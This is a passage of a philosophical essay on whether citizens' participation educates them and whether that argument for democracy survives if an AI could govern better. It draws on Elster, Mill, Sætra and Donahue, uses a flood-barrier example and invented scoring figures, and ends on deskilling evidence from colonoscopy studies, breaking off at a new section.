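Elster does not object to noticing the benefits of an existing institution. Tocqueville credited Americans' practical intelligence mainly to their long use of juries in civil cases. He wrote that he did not know whether juries were useful to the parties, but "I am certain it is highly beneficial to those who decide the litigation". Elster thinks this made perfect sense from a visitor assessing the system from a distance, but is incoherent as a public reason for adopting it. He says the makers of a constitution may secretly hope for such effects but cannot coherently appeal to them. In *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries*, he later applied this to Tocqueville's remark, writing that,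 true or not, it "cannot be made publicly as a defense of the jury system".

Suppose a judge told twelve jurors that she had no idea whether they would reach a better verdict than she would, and that the state had called them in to improve their minds. They might well wonder why they should spend a third day studying bank statements. The woman suing over an unpaid debt would also have a complaint, because she came for the right verdict and the court is using her case as teaching material. Her complaint does not depend on Elster's theory of by-products, since it would be just as fair if the jurors learned a great deal.

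Yet Dzur notes in *Democracy's "Free School"* that American public education campaigns quote Tocqueville's comments on the jury alongside Thomas Jefferson's description of it as the "bulwark of democracy". Elster could reply that Jefferson's phrase gives jurors a reason to care about the verdict, so education is not the main reason the campaigns offer. Mill likewise published his educative argument, but it was never his only argument for popular government.

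Elster's objection is weak when education is offered as a further reason for participation. The conclusion of the educative argument is only that taking part has a value beyond the decisions it produces, which he could accept. He wants politics to be mainly a means to good decisions, but leaves some room for it to be an end in itself. Mill's jurors even illustrate his point, since they follow the evidence because the verdict depends on them.

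### Founders and members

The political theorists Joseph Chan and David Miller replied to Elster in a 1991 critical note. According to De-Shalit's *On behalf of "the participation of the people"* (1997), they distinguish between deciding whether to enter a political process and acting within it. People already involved act to get results. But when citizens debate which institutions to have, Chan and Miller write, "it would be relevant to cite psychological by-products". This challenges premise 3, because it means a society can choose an institution for one reason while people take part in it for another.

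Something similar often happens outside politics. A widower joins a chess club because his daughter thinks he needs company. Once a game starts he wants to win, and the company is better because he does. Knowing why he joined doesn't spoil his game. In the same way, a town might give its parks budget to a board of residents hoping to make them more capable, and the members can still argue about the playground because they want a good one.

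Elster had already allowed for founders who hope to educate citizens but don't tell them so. But secrecy is an uncomfortable basis for a democracy, because it treats citizens as pupils who must not know they are being taught. Chan and Miller's version avoids this, since the same citizens can hold both reasons openly and act on them at different times.

Members will sometimes confuse the two reasons. A member who is losing the argument about the playground may say that the board exists to develop people, so the newcomers should get their way this year even though their plan is worse. If the others agree, they have started making decisions for their educational effect. A sensible board can resist this, though, and the risk doesn't make the arrangement incoherent.

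A more serious limit is that the reply works only if the members have something to care about. The rules give chess players something to care about, as the money does for members of the parks board. Chan and Miller's distinction explains how a society can adopt an institution for its educative effects, but it gives no reason to expect those effects once the institution's decisions stop mattering.

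### Schools and sports clubs

An activity can benefit those who take part even when that benefit is its stated purpose. Schools openly aim to develop their pupils, and the pupils learn to read. Youth football clubs advertise fitness and teamwork, and many of them deliver both.

Elster lists athletics, along with politics and chess, among the activities that satisfy people only if they have an independent goal, such as beating the opposition. So he could say that a football club may advertise teamwork, but its players learn it by trying to score. That answer is harder to apply to schools. A girl practising long division has the sort of goal he asks for, since she is trying to get the sum right. But she may be practising because she wants to get better at division, and wanting this does not stop her from improving.

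Premise 1 therefore looks false for some parts of civic capacity. People can aim directly at knowledge and skills, for example by taking an evening class on council budgets or practising a speech in front of a mirror. Public spirit fits Elster's description better. A woman who goes to meetings to become more public-spirited is thinking about her own character, whereas a public-spirited person would be thinking about the people on the housing list. Confidence is also hard to get by aiming at it, because a well-founded belief that one can achieve something in politics usually comes from having tried. Judgment is somewhere in between, because people can practise it on old cases, but for many public questions no teacher has an answer to mark them against.

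People who start with the wrong motive may still acquire a better one. Elster discusses an idea he associates with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that people who have to argue in terms of the common good will eventually come to care about it. He compares this to Pascal's view that people who act as if they have faith end up believing. In the same way, a student who joins the parks board to improve her CV could come to care about the drains after six months. But Elster warns that people sometimes change what they want only to relieve the discomfort of saying one thing and wanting another, and he doesn't think preferences formed like that are really their own.

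The evidence from assemblies and villages does not clearly support either side. The people in Dallas gained confidence without having any decision to make, while the villagers in Sierra Leone controlled a budget and changed little. So some gains may not require a serious practical purpose, and having one doesn't guarantee others. But a test of Elster's claim would need to vary what people believed the meetings were for, and none of these researchers did that. Researchers could give randomly chosen assemblies identical powers, and tell some that they were there to decide and others that they were there to learn. If Elster is right, the second group would learn less.

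### Real votes and harmless votes

The by-product objection is therefore fairly weak against democracy as it exists, because democracy's defenders can offer other reasons for it, above all the quality and safety of its decisions. If an AI made better decisions than people, the quality of decisions would become a reason to prefer the AI. Apart from people's right to a say, education would then be nearly the only reason left for participation. It would have to be the main reason, which Elster says it cannot be.

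This problem creates a practical dilemma. If citizens' votes can change the outcome, they will sometimes make it worse than the AI's choice. If they can't, voting is only an exercise, and Mill thought most people do not think hard unless their thoughts have a practical use.

Let *p* be the probability that citizens' votes lead to a different decision from the AI's, and *L* the average loss when they do. The expected loss from letting citizens decide is then *p* × *L*. A government can reduce *p* to zero by ignoring the vote, but this also removes citizens' reason to think about it. It can keep *L* small by letting them vote only where mistakes do little harm, although they may then care less about the result. The expected loss is also zero if citizens have full power and always agree with the AI, but they may agree without having thought about the question.

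### The flood barrier

Suppose a town of 20,000 people on a tidal river has to choose between two flood barriers. An AI with a long and accurate record recommends gates at the river mouth, which would cost £40 million and let through one flood every 200 years on average. A wall along the quay would cost £45 million and let through one every 100 years. Each flood that gets through would do about £100 million of damage. The designs are otherwise equally good, so the gates are better.

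If the vote is binding, there may be a one in ten chance that the wall wins, perhaps because a popular former mayor has been promising it for years. The wall costs £5 million more to build. It also raises the chance of a flood each year by half a percentage point, adding £25 million of expected damage over 50 years. Choosing the wall would therefore lose £30 million in total, so a one in ten chance of choosing it is an expected loss of £3 million, or £150 for each resident.

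That is the expected cost of a real vote, and a town might reasonably pay it if the campaign made its people much more capable. But the evidence that voting does this is mixed, and the £150 is an average of losses that would fall unevenly. If the wall wins and the river overtops it, the houses on the lowest streets will flood, including those of people who voted for the gates. Like the woman with the unpaid debt, these residents can object that others were educated at their expense, and the objection is much stronger if people drown.

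Now suppose that the council will build the gates whatever the result. A nurse coming home from a night shift has no reason to read the engineers' summary, and she probably won't. The council could hide that it has already decided. This might work for a while, because the Chartists were serious as a result of believing they could win, and that belief did not have to be correct. But the council would be relying on a reason that it could never give in public. When the residents found out, they would correctly conclude that the council does not respond to their votes.

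The vote might also be binding and go heavily in favour of the gates. The town then loses nothing, and its people keep the power to refuse. But they can reach the right answer without looking at either design, by noticing that the AI has usually been right. Knowing when to trust an expert is a useful part of civic judgment, though much less than Mill wanted people to learn. Elster says he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it than if it were unanimous, because people may change their views to match the majority's. His worry applies equally to people who adopt a machine's views.

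A few residents might study the designs anyway, because they like engineering or do not trust the AI. If the AI sometimes makes mistakes, their checking has the practical purpose that both Mill and Elster require. But the more reliable the AI becomes, the less often their checking will change anything, and the harder it will be to persuade others to join them.

### Questions without a plainly best answer

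In that example one design was better in every respect, which seldom happens. Suppose instead that the gates would destroy a salt marsh and leave 60 houses downstream unprotected, while the wall would save both but cost more and block the town's view of the river. The AI can forecast all of these effects but, as with the rural hospital, the forecasts don't determine how to weigh them. People therefore have no agreed value for *L* in the formula, and nobody can simply say that a vote for the wall makes things worse.

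Elster suggests that disagreements of this kind may be legitimate and impossible to resolve, because there may be more than one ultimate value. He adds that time for discussion is always limited, so people usually have to vote before they all agree. Voting on questions of value also seems to answer his objection. Residents who vote on the marsh and the 60 houses have a serious purpose, which is to get the barrier they think is right, and nobody has to tell them that voting is good for them.

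Even when a question has no plainly best answer, some answers can still be bad. A majority might abandon the 60 houses simply because it outnumbers their residents, and most moral views would condemn that. Real participation therefore still risks bad decisions, though people will disagree about how serious that risk is.

Residents would also get less practice in some parts of civic capacity. Elster observes that groups tend to adopt whichever theory makes the arrangement they profit from look like the only way to serve the common good. The owners of a quayside hotel, for example, may persuade themselves that the wall would never hold. If everyone accepted the AI's forecasts, the owners would have to argue openly that their guests' view matters more than 60 houses. The debate would be more honest and might teach people more about each other's interests, but it would teach them less about weighing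 evidence.

Somebody also has to decide which questions are questions of value and which options go to a vote. Elster points out that social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective choice, starts from a fixed list of options and so leaves out how agendas can be manipulated. If the AI draws up the list, residents who take it as given will likewise miss problems with how it was drawn up. The AI may never have offered to move the 60 households to higher ground, or it may have treated the marsh as a drainage problem for engineers rather than a question of value. Residents would need some technical knowledge to notice this, and they no longer have much reason to acquire it.

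De-Shalit imagines a computer that might remove even questions of value from politics. It weighs the arguments on each side, works out how each side could answer the other, and reaches the best decisions. He thinks we would still resent it, because we value taking part ourselves. The surveys on replacing politicians with AI make that prediction less secure than it may have seemed in 1997. The educative argument gives a different reason to object. Residents who spent a month arguing about the marsh might learn to see it as the people in the downstream houses do, but they would learn nothing if a machine worked out their eventual conclusion in seconds.

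But if the computer's decision is the best one, letting the residents decide again risks a worse one, as it did when the gates were plainly better. Questions of value avoid this problem completely only if there is no best answer for a computer to find, and the residents' own choice settles what sort of town they will live in. In that case, the main reason to let them vote is that the town is theirs, which is the argument from self-determination. Whatever they learn from voting would be a by-product, as Elster says it must be.

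## If AI governed better, would citizens still need what participation teaches?

Residents who vote on a flood barrier may learn something from it, even if that can't be their main reason for voting. If an AI governs better than they do, they no longer need what they learn for governing, so a defender of the educative argument has to explain what else it is good for.

### A ferry beside a bridge

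One objection is that the argument is circular. Citizens should take part in government because that makes them capable, and they need to be capable because they take part in government. Similarly, a town with a new bridge might keep its old rowing ferry running so that the ferrymen stay in practice. If the town wants practised ferrymen only to row the ferry, it might as well close the ferry.

On Pateman's account, citizens become capable by taking part in politics, and then take part more capably. This is circular, but nobody minds while participation also produces laws and public services, which people want for their own sake. In the same way, ferrymen row better because they row every day, and their rowing also gets people across the river. The circularity becomes a problem only when an AI can produce better laws and services without citizens, as a bridge lets people cross without ferrymen.

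Even if AI governed better than people, capable citizens might still improve its decisions. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue, 2025) defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to decide correctly than any humans, individually or collectively. Such an AI could do better with people checking it, as long as they corrected more mistakes than they introduced. Citizens may also have information that the AI lacks. After a clinic moves across town, for example, the AI's records might show that a woman has begun to miss appointments, but not that the new waiting room frightens her son, unless she says so. These contributions would shrink as the AI improved.

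The town might have other reasons to keep the ferry. Rowing keeps the ferrymen healthy, and some people may think it worth doing well for its own sake. Civic capacity may likewise help people in the rest of their lives, or be part of living well. If so, people have a reason to want it even when they don't need it for governing, and the argument is no longer circular. The town might also keep the ferry in case the bridge falls down, but keeping civic capacity as insurance against a failing AI is a separate argument.

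### Capable people without political power

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published an essay on handing power to virtuous AIs. One reader commented that most people already have almost no political power but still have agency in their own lives, and that they might have even more agency under a benevolent emperor.

The distinction is a good one, but people need ability as well as freedom to run their own lives. If an AI ruled, a tenant would be just as free to argue with her insurance company, but she might never learn how without council hearings to practise at.

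It is hard to say how many people learn such things from politics. The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* describes modern politics as "a system for making decisions rather than citizens", and attributes this partly to the size of modern states. In the small states of the ancient world, the people who had a right to decide knew one another and could make laws that directly affected them. Most people in a huge modern state cannot do this, and representative democracy exists partly to spare them the effort. The loss under automated rule would therefore fall mainly on jurors, councillors and people who go to meetings.

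### A tie at 105

Benefits outside politics therefore save the argument from circularity, but they still have to be weighed against better government. The figures here are invented, and they pretend that a single scale can measure everything that makes people's lives go well:

- Democracy's policies are worth 90. What participation does for citizens, which may be called their formation, is worth 15. The total is 105.
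- The AI's policies are worth 100. Without participation, clubs and workplaces can still supply 5 of the 15 points of formation. The total is also 105.

In general, let *D* and *A* be the value of the policies under democracy and under the AI, *F* the value of citizens' formation when they participate, and *S* the part of it that substitutes can supply. Democracy does better overall if

*F* − *S* > *A* − *D*.

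With these figures, both sides of the inequality equal 10, so the two systems tie. The defender of democracy can't claim the full 15 points, because people would get 5 of them anyway. Premise 3 of the educative argument, that nothing else develops people as well, therefore matters a great deal.

The 15 points must also exclude formation's effect on policy, because the 90 already includes it. Perhaps democracy would deliver only 80 if its citizens learned nothing from taking part. That 10-point gain is a good reason to educate citizens in a democracy, but it doesn't justify preferring democracy to an AI that delivers 100.

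An instrumentalist can consistently accept this way of weighing. The American philosopher Richard Arneson, one of the best-known defenders of instrumentalism, holds that democracy is legitimate when it produces better results over time than any feasible alternative. Those results can include the condition of the citizens, so Arneson can count the 15 points. The moral obligation to hand government over to an AI, which Lechterman derives from instrumentalism, then depends on whether the AI has the higher total. The policy scores of 100 and 90 don't settle that because they leave out the condition of the citizens.

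An instrumentalist would also consider other options. An AI government might spend some of its gains on community halls and evening classes, giving up 3 points elsewhere to raise formation from 5 to 10, for a total of 107. A democracy might let the AI advise its parliament, raising the value of its policies to 95 while keeping all 15 points of formation, for a total of 110. The advised democracy would score higher than both original systems, even though the AI makes better policy when it rules alone.

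### Who would change which figure

Small changes to the figures break the tie:

| Change to the invented figures | Democracy | AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 + 15 = 105 | 100 + 5 = 105 |
| Participation teaches about half as much | 90 + 8 = 98 | 100 + 5 = 105 |
| Clubs decline once politics is gone | 90 + 15 = 105 | 100 + 2 = 102 |
| Schools and clubs replace most of what politics taught | 90 + 15 = 105 | 100 + 12 = 112 |
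| The AI's policies are far better | 90 + 15 = 105 | 130 + 5 = 135 |

Supporters of AI rule would probably start with research finding that juries, assemblies and village projects have small effects on people, or none. The philosophical paper *Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?* (2026) suggests that voting may even make people worse. It concerns intellectual responsibility, the virtue of someone who reliably recognises what she ought to find out or think through, and does it partly because she ought to. On this account, a responsible voter knows, or has good reason to believe, that her choice will serve the common good at least as well as the alternatives. Finding that out takes a lot of work, and voting well brings her almost no benefit. Voters therefore have a strong incentive to be careless, and because people form virtues and vices by habit, voting teaches carelessness. The paper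 concludes that voters need to have the virtue before they vote.

This argument is based on incentives rather than data about voters. It fits badly with Shineman's finding that people with an incentive to vote became better informed, though a well-informed voter may still believe only what suits her party. Voting once every year or two also seems too rare to form much of a habit, good or bad. And the argument applies less to juries, because one juror in twelve can change a verdict and so has much more reason to be careful than a voter does. The paper's own model of responsibility is a juror in the film *12 Angry Men*, who persuades the other eleven to go back over the evidence against a young man accused of killing his father.

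Defenders of democracy would say that the figures don't show how slowly the loss would appear. The first people to live under an AI would have grown up voting, sitting on juries and arguing about taxes, and they would keep much of what they had learned. Researchers who studied the system after ten years might put formation at 14 and conclude that the AI was clearly better. Formation would fall to 5 later, as people who had never taken part in governing replaced those who had.

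The two sides would also disagree about how to weigh better policy against what citizens learn by participating. Defenders of democracy could draw on Mill, who held in *Utilitarianism* that some pleasures are so much better in kind that people who know both kinds would not give them up for any amount of the lesser ones. He ranked pleasures of the intellect and the moral sentiments among the higher. Someone who takes this view may refuse to give up the exercise of judgment for shorter queues and lower taxes, however large the improvement.

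But good policy also saves lives, and a patient who dies because the ambulance came too late loses the higher pleasures as well as the lower ones. Mill's ranking does little to support the case for democracy if the AI's extra 10 points consist mainly of lives saved, and more if they consist of small conveniences for people who are already comfortable.

Averages also don't show who gains. The people who gain most from participation are those who participate often, and they tend to be more educated, whereas the people who gain most from better policy may be ill or poor. Two very different societies can therefore have the same total of 105, and someone who gives priority to the worst off would not rank them equally.

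### Sætra's magical decision box

It might be possible to have the AI's policies without losing the 15 points. The political theorist Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues for something close to this. A technocracy is government by technical experts, and in his version the expert is an AI. His argument has three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those are.
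2. It should then carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. AI is better than people at finding and carrying out the best policies in certain areas, such as engineering and complex economic questions.

Sætra concludes that AI should have the power to make and carry out policy, while people keep control of the values. He asks readers to imagine a "magical decision box" and does not claim that AI could govern this way in 2020. A society finds the box, gives it goals and limits, and learns through rigorous tests that its policies serve those goals much better than policies from human experts, though nobody can work out how it produces them. He would use such a box if a good God had made it. Because people make AI, he wants a council to supervise it and a way to take back its power.

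Sætra briefly considers the educative argument. He accepts that people learn from politics and that, on this argument, the benefit could outweigh the harm of worse policies. But he thinks there is little reason to accept worse policies if citizens can help design the system that makes them. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for transporting donated food. The service became more efficient, and people thought it fairer. Sætra adds that if human politics dealt only with fundamental values, it would be easier to understand and more people might join in. He hopes to get most of the benefit of both better policies and participation, which in the invented figures would be close to 100 plus 15.

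Whether Sætra can answer the educative argument depends on how much people learn from designing an algorithm. A volunteer who helps decide whether distant food banks should get priority has to weigh other people's needs, which is a good part of what Mill wanted. But once the algorithm is running, it makes thousands of decisions without her, whereas a member of a parish council has to come back next month and deal with whatever went wrong. Sætra could have citizens revise the algorithm regularly, though each revision could also make it worse.

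His own scheme also depends on civic capacity, because citizens have to choose the society's values and a council has to notice when the AI fails to serve those values. He calls educating the population a "vital precondition" of AI technocracy. The circularity objection applies to a ruler like the algocrat, which works out the values for itself, but not to his proposal, in which citizens still do some of the governing and need to be fit for it.

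Sætra has since become more doubtful. In a later podcast interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says that a society has no fixed goals for a machine to pursue, because people keep re-establishing their goals and values through the messy process of democracy. This undermines his first premise, which seems to let people settle their values first and leave the policies to an expert. A town's residents may say they value low taxes more than libraries in general, but learn how much they value their own library only when it is about to close. If people learn what they value by making such decisions, an AI that decides for them also weakens their ability to instruct it.

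According to an article from the University of Oslo, Sætra also concludes that people who think human involvement in politics is important may need to develop new and stronger defences of it.

### Classrooms, choirs and an AI tutor

An AI government could keep every school open and teach more civics than schools do now. Pupils don't need a vote to learn how a budget works, how to check a claim or how to speak to a room of strangers. In the interview, Sætra also recommends teaching democratic skills from early on. But school ends at about eighteen, and people forget what they don't use. Many adults who studied French for years can no longer hold a conversation in it. Under automated rule, civics would be harder to teach than French, because pupils would have less reason to expect to use it.

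Associations keep adults in practice at making decisions together. A choir that rents a hall has to set its subscription, deal with a treasurer who has lost receipts, and decide whether to replace a conductor whom half the members want to keep. The members live with the results, so they have the responsibility that Mill thought people learn from.

Club members can also leave. A tenor who loses an argument about the conductor can join another choir, but a citizen who loses an argument about taxes still has to pay them. Choir members also share a liking for singing, and may well be alike in other ways. Clubs are therefore good at teaching people to run things together, but less good at teaching them to live with decisions they opposed, alongside people they would not have chosen.

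Workplaces mix people more and are harder to leave. The evidence that people carry what they learn at work into politics is weak, but that matters less here. A nurse who learns to run a difficult meeting on her ward can use the skill there and at her son's school, even if she never uses it in politics.

Clubs might weaken if politics disappeared. Tocqueville thought that people learn the habit of associating largely in politics, and he observed that other associations are rare in countries that prohibit political ones. An AI ruler would not have to prohibit any, but a tenants' association exists partly to put pressure on the council, and some members would lose interest if pressure no longer worked. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that scholars of AI and democracy should pay less attention to deliberation and selection by lot, and more to lasting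 publics and how they shape what people do together. People probably learn more from groups that last for years than from a weekend assembly. But many of these groups need a government they can influence, so they would be poor substitutes for politics if it ended.

An AI could also teach citizens directly, giving every resident the kind of individual tutoring that no town could afford from human tutors. It could take a retired bus driver through the accounts of the hospital that the region wants to close, argue the villagers' side against him and then change sides. It could point out that he accepts weak evidence whenever it favours his own village. It could also give him a simulated term on the council, covering four years of consequences in a month of evenings.

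He would probably learn a good deal about evidence and procedure. But the tutor has no agreed answer to mark him against on whether the closure is fair to the villagers. If it uses its own answer, he learns to agree with the AI. If it doesn't mark him, he gets practice without correction, as in much political argument between people. He also knows that nobody will lose a hospital if he gets it wrong.

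The tutor would also be teaching the people best placed to criticise the government, whether it served that government or was the government itself. It would have to teach them to find faults in its own decisions, but an AI that believed its decisions were right might present every fault they found as a misunderstanding. In *Prof. Allen*, an interview published by the European Center for Populism Studies, the political theorist Danielle Allen says that "AI should strengthen human judgment, not replace it." A ruler that was also a good tutor would strengthen people's judgment while replacing it in government. Mill expected people with such a teacher to demand the ruler's power. If they didn't, they would have no public decisions on which to use the judgment they had developed.

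These substitutes could probably supply more than 5 of the 15 points if a government took them seriously. They are better at building knowledge and skills than public spirit, which Mill thought grows out of acting for other people, including people one would not meet in a choir.

### What a people achieves

Donahue's defence of democracy doesn't depend on whether politics teaches anything. He argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI. Two objections that Sætra takes from the philosopher David Estlund illustrate this. Giving university graduates extra votes would favour the groups that already send most people to university, and those groups might have biases that lead to bad decisions. Both objections concern people who belong to social groups. An AI has no social class to favour, though Sætra points out that it can pick up biases from its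 data and its makers.

Donahue then offers an objection that he thinks applies to every form of epistocracy, including rule by AI. His Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to the individuals in it, too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement.

A country might argue about the death penalty for thirty years before abolishing it. Some citizens march, some change their minds after a wrongful execution, and a majority finally votes for abolition. The citizens can then say that they ended the death penalty. An AI might have abolished it in its first week, giving the country a better law thirty years sooner, but the abolition would not have been the country's own achievement. Individual citizens could still be brave and generous under the AI, for instance by visiting prisoners.

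This differs from the educative argument because an achievement can be valuable even if nobody learns from it. A people could learn everything that schools, choirs and simulated councils can teach and still have achieved nothing by doing so. In the invented figures, achievement would need its own entry, and the substitutes would add little to it. They might add something, since volunteers can found a lifeboat service without governing anyone, but volunteers can't abolish the death penalty.

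Accepting the objection means accepting harm to other people. People were executed during those thirty years while the country reached abolition by itself, and their families might reasonably say that it had no right to take so long. A people's record also includes its failures, and some countries have voted for things that their grandchildren are ashamed of. So the chance to build a record is valuable only if people use it well often enough, or if being responsible for one's failures is also valuable.

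An AI that only advised would avoid part of the loss. It might have shown the country in the first year that its courts were convicting innocent people, and left the decision to the voters. They could still take credit for abolition, just as a man who gives up smoking on his doctor's advice can take credit for quitting. They could take less credit if they merely approved whatever the AI suggested. Donahue says his objection offers guidance on using digital technology in politics however good the technology becomes at identifying correct decisions. On this reading, the objection favours advice over rule even when the advice is always right.

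### Is civic judgment good in itself?

The educative argument can also appeal to perfectionism, the view that some activities and traits make a life better whether or not the person wants them. A perfectionist may count civic judgment among these. Citizens use it to work out what would be fair to everyone affected by a decision, and they answer to each other for the result. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who called human beings political animals and, on one reading, thought they could fulfil their nature only by taking part in governing.

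A perfectionist of this kind thinks people need to exercise the ability as well as have it. A pianist who never touches a piano still has a skill, but she is missing what made it worth having. Under automated rule, schools and tutors could teach people civic judgment but couldn't give them occasions to exercise it with real authority. Part of the 15 points would therefore be lost, however good the substitutes were.

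Sætra gives several replies to the claim that people need politics to flourish. Few people are politically active now, so replacing officials with an AI might change little for most people. Aristotle himself can be read as ranking the philosopher's life above the statesman's. And someone who thinks pleasure makes life good could prefer wealth and leisure under an AI to hardship and political participation. The first reply is the weakest against a perfectionist, who would say that most people already lack something they need to flourish.

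It is harder to explain why civic judgment should be special. People also exercise judgment and responsibility when they raise children or run a hospital ward, and they could still do so under an AI government. A perfectionist can answer that politics is the only activity in which people decide, as equals, on rules that will bind strangers as well as themselves. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that a devoted mother who never votes has a worse life than a town councillor. A more plausible perfectionism treats civic judgment as one good among many, which a large enough improvement in policy could outweigh.

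Another reader of the Forethought essay quotes a Chinese classic, the *Zhuangzi*, in which a marsh pheasant has to walk ten steps for food and a hundred for a drink. It still would not want to live in a cage, even if its keeper treated it like a king. The story captures what many people dislike about a comfortable life under a perfect ruler. But a caged pheasant would lose its freedom to walk about, while the subjects of a good AI might be free to do almost anything except govern.

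### The liberal complaint

Many liberals object to perfectionism in politics because they think the state should not take sides when citizens disagree about what makes a life good. A nun, a violinist and a man who looks after his disabled brother may all have no time for politics and still live well by their own standards. If the state rejects a better government on the grounds that political activity is good for people, all three must live under a worse one for the sake of an ideal they don't share.

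A perfectionist can reply that the state already spends everyone's taxes on museums, and that democracy doesn't force anyone to stand for the council. But a museum costs each taxpayer very little. If keeping democracy means that the brother waits another year for an operation, his carer has a much stronger complaint than the taxpayer. Some perfectionists would reject the demand for neutrality altogether, as Arneson has done in other work. They could then count civic judgment as a good even for people who don't want it, but they would still have to show that it is valuable enough to justify the brother's wait.

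The complaint applies to AI governments too. An AI that tried to make its subjects more public-spirited would be promoting an ideal of character, and could do so far more thoroughly than any school board. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), which examines who should decide the values that AI systems follow, treats "value imposition" as an objection that holds whatever the consequences. A liberal who accepted AI rule for better hospitals might therefore refuse to let the AI make up the lost 15 points by improving people's characters.

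Liberals can still support civic education. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls rejected the idea that people find the good life mainly in politics. But he did not object to the claim that citizens need political virtues and an active part in public life to protect their freedoms. Liberals can make this argument without telling the nun how to live. It also treats civic capacity as insurance rather than as part of a good life.

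Another liberal reason for participation concerns self-respect. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), people's self-respect rests partly on seeing themselves as sources of valid claims, and deferring to a supposedly superintelligent AI would undermine that view of themselves. Nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgment, so people would come to defer blindly. Unlike perfectionism, this argument doesn't rank ways of life, because people need self-respect whether or not they choose a political life.

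AI rule might not have this effect. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* holds that a healthy democracy depends on citizens seeing each other as capable enough to take part. Citizens can be capable enough even if a machine is better. Chess players lose to the programs on their phones and still respect each other's play. But they also keep playing each other, so they see what other people can do. Citizens who had stopped deciding anything together would have to take each other's judgment largely on trust.

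## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgment?

Citizens who had handed their decisions to an AI could rely on each other's judgment only if it stayed sound. Nobody has yet been able to study whether it would in a population governed by AI. But researchers have tested doctors, programmers, school pupils and voters who let AI do part of their thinking, and the results are more mixed than the usual warnings suggest.

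### Three councillors

Suppose a town council starts using an AI to draft its budget. The change could weaken the council in three ways:

- Losing a skill: a councillor who has read budgets for twenty years stops reading them. Five years later she no longer notices when a cost has moved from one year to the next.
- Never acquiring it: a councillor elected after the AI arrived has never worked through a budget, so he has no skill to lose.
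- Ceasing to check: a retired accountant on the council could find an error if he looked for one. But the last forty drafts were right, so he approves the next one unread.

Deskilling means losing an ability, or failing to acquire it, because a machine or another person now does the task. The accountant isn't deskilled yet, but he will be if he never looks at a budget again. The council would need to give the experienced councillor practice, the newcomer teaching, and the accountant a reason to look at the draft budget, such as knowing that the clerk sometimes plants a mistake in it.

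### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how these effects combine. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* was about the people who run automated industrial processes, and its central argument has four steps:

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job they understand well, which are mostly the routine parts.
2. The human operator is left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
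3. Because the operator rarely runs the process by hand, his skill fades.
4. When he does have to take over, something unusual has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than he did before automation.

Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

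If an AI governed but citizens could override it, they would be in the operator's position. Suppose a regional assembly can overrule an AI on hospital closures but does so only once in ten years. The case it takes up will probably be unusual, and few of its members will ever have decided whether to close a hospital. Unlike an overheating boiler, which can set off an alarm, an unfair closure may look just like a fair one on paper, so members may not even know when to step in.

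We need measurements to know how quickly and how far skills fade, because Bainbridge's argument does not establish either. Some of the most careful measurements come from medicine.

### Endoscopists with and without the software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths some of which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared doctors' unaided performance before and after they began using such software routinely. The study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of these procedures before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this and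 other research on AI and clinical reasoning.

That is about six fewer patients in every hundred, a large drop. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients. Sánchez concludes that such studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent after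 its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the last rate was no better or worse than the first. The six experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

Both studies could be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using the software with other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the software is gone. They also cite research showing that doctors move their eyes less across the screen when such software is running. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear may still have her skill but look less carefully on a day without the software, then look carefully again once she knows it is gone for good.

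The Norwegian trial is reassuring but not conclusive. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and beginners also improve with time, which could hide some harm caused by the software. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found.

Other results suggest that using the software does not weaken doctors' skills. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline after their hospital adopted the software. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with the software later performed better colonoscopies, though the study reviewed past records from only six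 doctors.

Patients often benefit when doctors use the software. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, the software raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. So even if doctors' unaided skill does decline, a patient may be better off with a slightly weaker doctor and working software. The decline harms patients when the software is missing or wrong.

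### Learning with the answer to hand

The endoscopists already knew their job. The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning, because several studies of learners assigned AI at random.

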